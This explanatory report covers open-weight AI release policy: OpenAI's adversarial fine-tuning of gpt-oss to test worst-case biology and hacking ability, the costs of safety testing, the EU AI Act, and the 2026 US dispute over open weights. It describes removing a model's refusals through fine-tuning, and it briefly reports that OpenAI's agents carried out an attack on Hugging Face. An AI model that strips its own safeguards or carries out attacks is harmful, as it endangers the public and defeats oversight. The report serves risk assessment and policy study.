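Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to win publicity. Others objected that scientists couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't download. The delay also couldn't stop other people from building an equivalent model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI's staff. He thought researchers should practise restraint before a truly dangerous model arrived.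 A year later he helped found EleutherAI to build a public equivalent of GPT-3.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers often test whether the model they plan to release refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change it first. For gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore simulated an attack by a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. It used its best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private.

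The model's refusals were a poor guide to what it could do. The released version scored about zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability, and the altered version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20% on the same questions.

The table gives the main results for the altered versions. o3 was a closed OpenAI model.

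| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Better on long written questions, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | OpenAI had no human scores, but the model broke into none of five simulated networks without hints |
| o3 | One point better on one test, worse on OpenAI's others | Three points lower on professional-level hacking challenges |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | OpenAI made no comparison |

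SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already placed o3 below that level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, even after the extra training. By then OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so gpt-oss was less capable in that area than a product the company already sold.

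OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through the tests, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and did about as well as gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell, even though the model had not changed. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because many small steps could still lead to a dangerous model.

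#### What the outside reviewers could do

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft, private details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. At their suggestion, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote a new test whose answers were not online. It declined to run every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

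The reviewers improved the test but had no power to stop the release. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and it had a commercial interest in the result.

#### The limits of the test

No such test can find the strongest possible attack, so its result is only a lower bound:

ability reached in the test ≤ ability a better attack could reach

The right-hand side can rise after release as attackers find better methods, while the weights stay public. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Most of their biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results had margins of error of several points.

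Their comparison with other open models probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not train the rival models for harmful abilities. But their cybersecurity result may not hold for later models. The altered model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and developers are trying to fix all these problems in ordinary AI agents.

### What developers did before the open releases of 2026

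Of the ten organisations that Casper and colleagues surveyed, only OpenAI described a test of this kind. The table compares gpt-oss with five open models from 2026.

| Model | A step taken to check or prepare it | What that step can't show |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI trained it for harm, compared it with a stated threshold and had outsiders review the method | What a better attack could achieve |
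| Kimi K3 | Moonshot opened it to users 11 days before publishing the weights, and two government institutes tested its cyber abilities | How much it could help with biological weapons |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek compared its abilities with those of closed models | Whether it refuses to help with harm |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta gave the open version extra safety training | Whether the training survives fine-tuning |
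| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral offered a preview for three weeks, then trained the model further | How the final weights differ from the preview |
| K2-Horizon | Its makers ran safety tests on all six models and on competitors' models | What the models do after tampering |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post that launched the model, mostly reports the model's results in programming, office work and research. It contains no tests of misuse and no threshold for release, though it promises more details of the evaluations in a technical report. It warns that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises users to set explicit limits. Such limits help careful businesses, but they don't protect people from a user who wants the model to attack them.

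UK AISI and CAISI had a chance to test Kimi K3 in the 11 days before its weights came out. OpenAI released GPT-2 in similar stages, but over nine months. Eleven days is long enough for automated tests but too short to study whether novices can use the model in a laboratory. The institutes published their findings but had no power to delay the weights' release.

For K2-Horizon, Xing describes 88 safety tasks in English and 311 tasks for AI agents. Each model gave 16,458 answers to the safety tasks, and another language model graded them. The agent tasks included plainly malicious requests, hidden instructions and attempts to wear down the model over several rounds. Because Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek V4 model have public weights, the K2-Horizon team could run the same tests on both without their developers' help.

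### What can a small project afford to test?

A project with a few million dollars can afford most automated tests. The estimates below use prices from earlier sections: $2 per chip-hour and Moonshot's $15 per million output tokens.

| Test | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse harmful requests? | 16,458 answers of 2,000 tokens each | About $500 |
| Can it attack a simulated network? | Ten attempts at $85 each | $850 |
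| Does one fine-tuning attack succeed? | A 7-billion-weight model and two chips for 17 hours | About $70 |
| Does any of many attacks succeed? | Nine methods with 40 settings each, on a 32-billion-weight model | About $114,000 |
| How does it compare with experts? | Twelve scientists for a week at $4,000 each | $48,000 |
| What could a well-funded attacker achieve? | The attacker's budget that OpenAI assumed | At least $1 million |

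All the items except the last cost roughly $163,000 in total, about 6% of the computing bill for Olmo 3. The figures exclude the cost of staff to set up the tests and recognise a suspicious result. They also apply only if the project can use existing questions. Writing new ones about dangerous biology costs far more, and a small group may have nobody qualified to do it.

A project can save money on testing by first comparing its model with those already available. If several downloadable models are clearly better at biology and hacking, an attacker has little reason to choose the new one, and the cheap tests are probably enough. This is the case for most releases by non-profits. A group that expects to publish one of the strongest open models needs the expensive tests and should budget for them before training starts. If it spends everything on training, it will find it hard to delay the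 release for a test it can't pay for.

The largest open models are harder for outsiders to test because they cost more to run. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, not counting any fine-tuning.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has applied to developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The developer then has four main duties:

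- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The Act waives the first two duties for free and open-source models, and their developers outside the EU don't need a legal representative there. The rationale is that publishing the weights, the design and instructions for use already gives other companies much of the information they need. The last two duties remain because publishing these things doesn't show whether the developer copied an author's work.

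Many open-weight models don't qualify for the waiver. To qualify, a model's licence must let people use, change and share it, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 4 therefore probably don't qualify. A developer may still ask for credit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Kimi K2's licence, which requires products above a certain size to display the model's name.

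#### Why the waiver ends at systemic risk

The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation.

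Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open models are not exempt from these duties, because publishing weights does not replace testing and makes later corrections harder. Protecting a model from theft can matter before release, but it makes little sense once anyone can download the model.

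Most fully open models are below the line. By the earlier calculations, the larger Olmo 3 took about a ninth of 10^25 operations and the larger Apertus about two-thirds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took almost four times the limit. Kimi K3 could be on either side. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 specialised blocks for each token, so it uses roughly

2.8 × 10^12 × 16 / 896 = 5 × 10^10 weights per token

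By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion training tokens, a little over twice the number used to train Kimi K2.

#### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model normally doesn't take on that developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines draw the line at one-third of the original computing:

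computing for the change > ⅓ × computing for the original model

Singapore's adaptation of Llama took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, only 1.3% of what it takes to train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Singapore's project would have exceeded the lower limit. A developer that doesn't disclose how much computing it used can therefore create extra duties for the people who build on its model.

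The one-third threshold is practical because computing is easy to count, but the amount of computing used to change a model has little to do with how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train it, so the person who does this doesn't become the provider, though other laws may apply to what that person does with the model.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

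The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and order its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is several times EleutherAI's annual budget in early 2025, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

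An order to withdraw a model has less effect if the model is open, because even if the developer deletes its own page, people in the EU can still use and share the copies they have already downloaded.

### The American dispute of 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and officials have generally supported open models. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models.

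California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a safety report when they release such a model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

Kimi K3 set off the national dispute because it came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, who runs a trade group for small technology companies, as calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

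#### The July letter

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google joined a little later. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as an opponent of open models two days before the letter's date.

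The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights. Their best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can study and adapt. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that a country relying on a few of them will suffer widely if one fails. The July attack on Hugging Face supports both points, since OpenAI's agents carried it out and the filters on closed models then hindered the investigation. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that other security researchers had made similar complaints about Anthropic's models.

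The letter asks the government to pay for computing, datasets and test tools, and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. The second request suits faults that a developer can fix afterwards, but it is risky for published weights, because nobody can withdraw them once someone has demonstrated a serious harm.

#### Why Anthropic didn't sign

Anthropic was the only leading American AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or the Chinese army.

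Amodei proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests before release, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt.

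Amodei's strongest objection to the letter concerns biology. A defender can repair software within days, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop, produce and distribute than a dangerous virus takes to spread. Giving attackers and defenders the same model could therefore help attackers more. He doesn't claim to know this, and wants tests to settle it before developers publish the weights.

Despite their quarrel, both sides reject a ban and want narrow laws against improper distillation, which the letter distinguishes from ordinary uses of the technique. They disagree mainly over what a developer should have to show before release.

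A test that measures only ability would give the same result for equally capable open and closed models. If regulators also count safeguards, the closed model can pass while the open one fails, because users can remove the open model's refusals. Applying the same test to both could therefore keep the strongest open models from release without a formal ban. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Such rules would benefit Anthropic, which sells only closed models.

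In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but expects that sophisticated attackers would get advanced AI anyway. It recommends basing rules on a model's abilities and risks instead of its openness. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the proposed tests would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

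#### The White House and Congress

The administration was divided. Sacks worried about overregulation, while Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to the news site Forkast. That accusation is about how Moonshot built Kimi K3 and would be just as serious if the company had kept the weights private. Amodei wrote that in the preceding months the administration had moved towards safety testing before release. In August, Chinese models were still among the most popular on OpenRouter, an American service, so the talk of a ban had not yet cut off American users.

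Members of Congress had proposed restrictions on Chinese AI before Kimi K3 appeared. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which could have made downloading a Chinese model illegal. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would bar only federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival countries. That ban would be much easier to enforce because the government controls what its agencies buy. Any of these bills that hasn't become law will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
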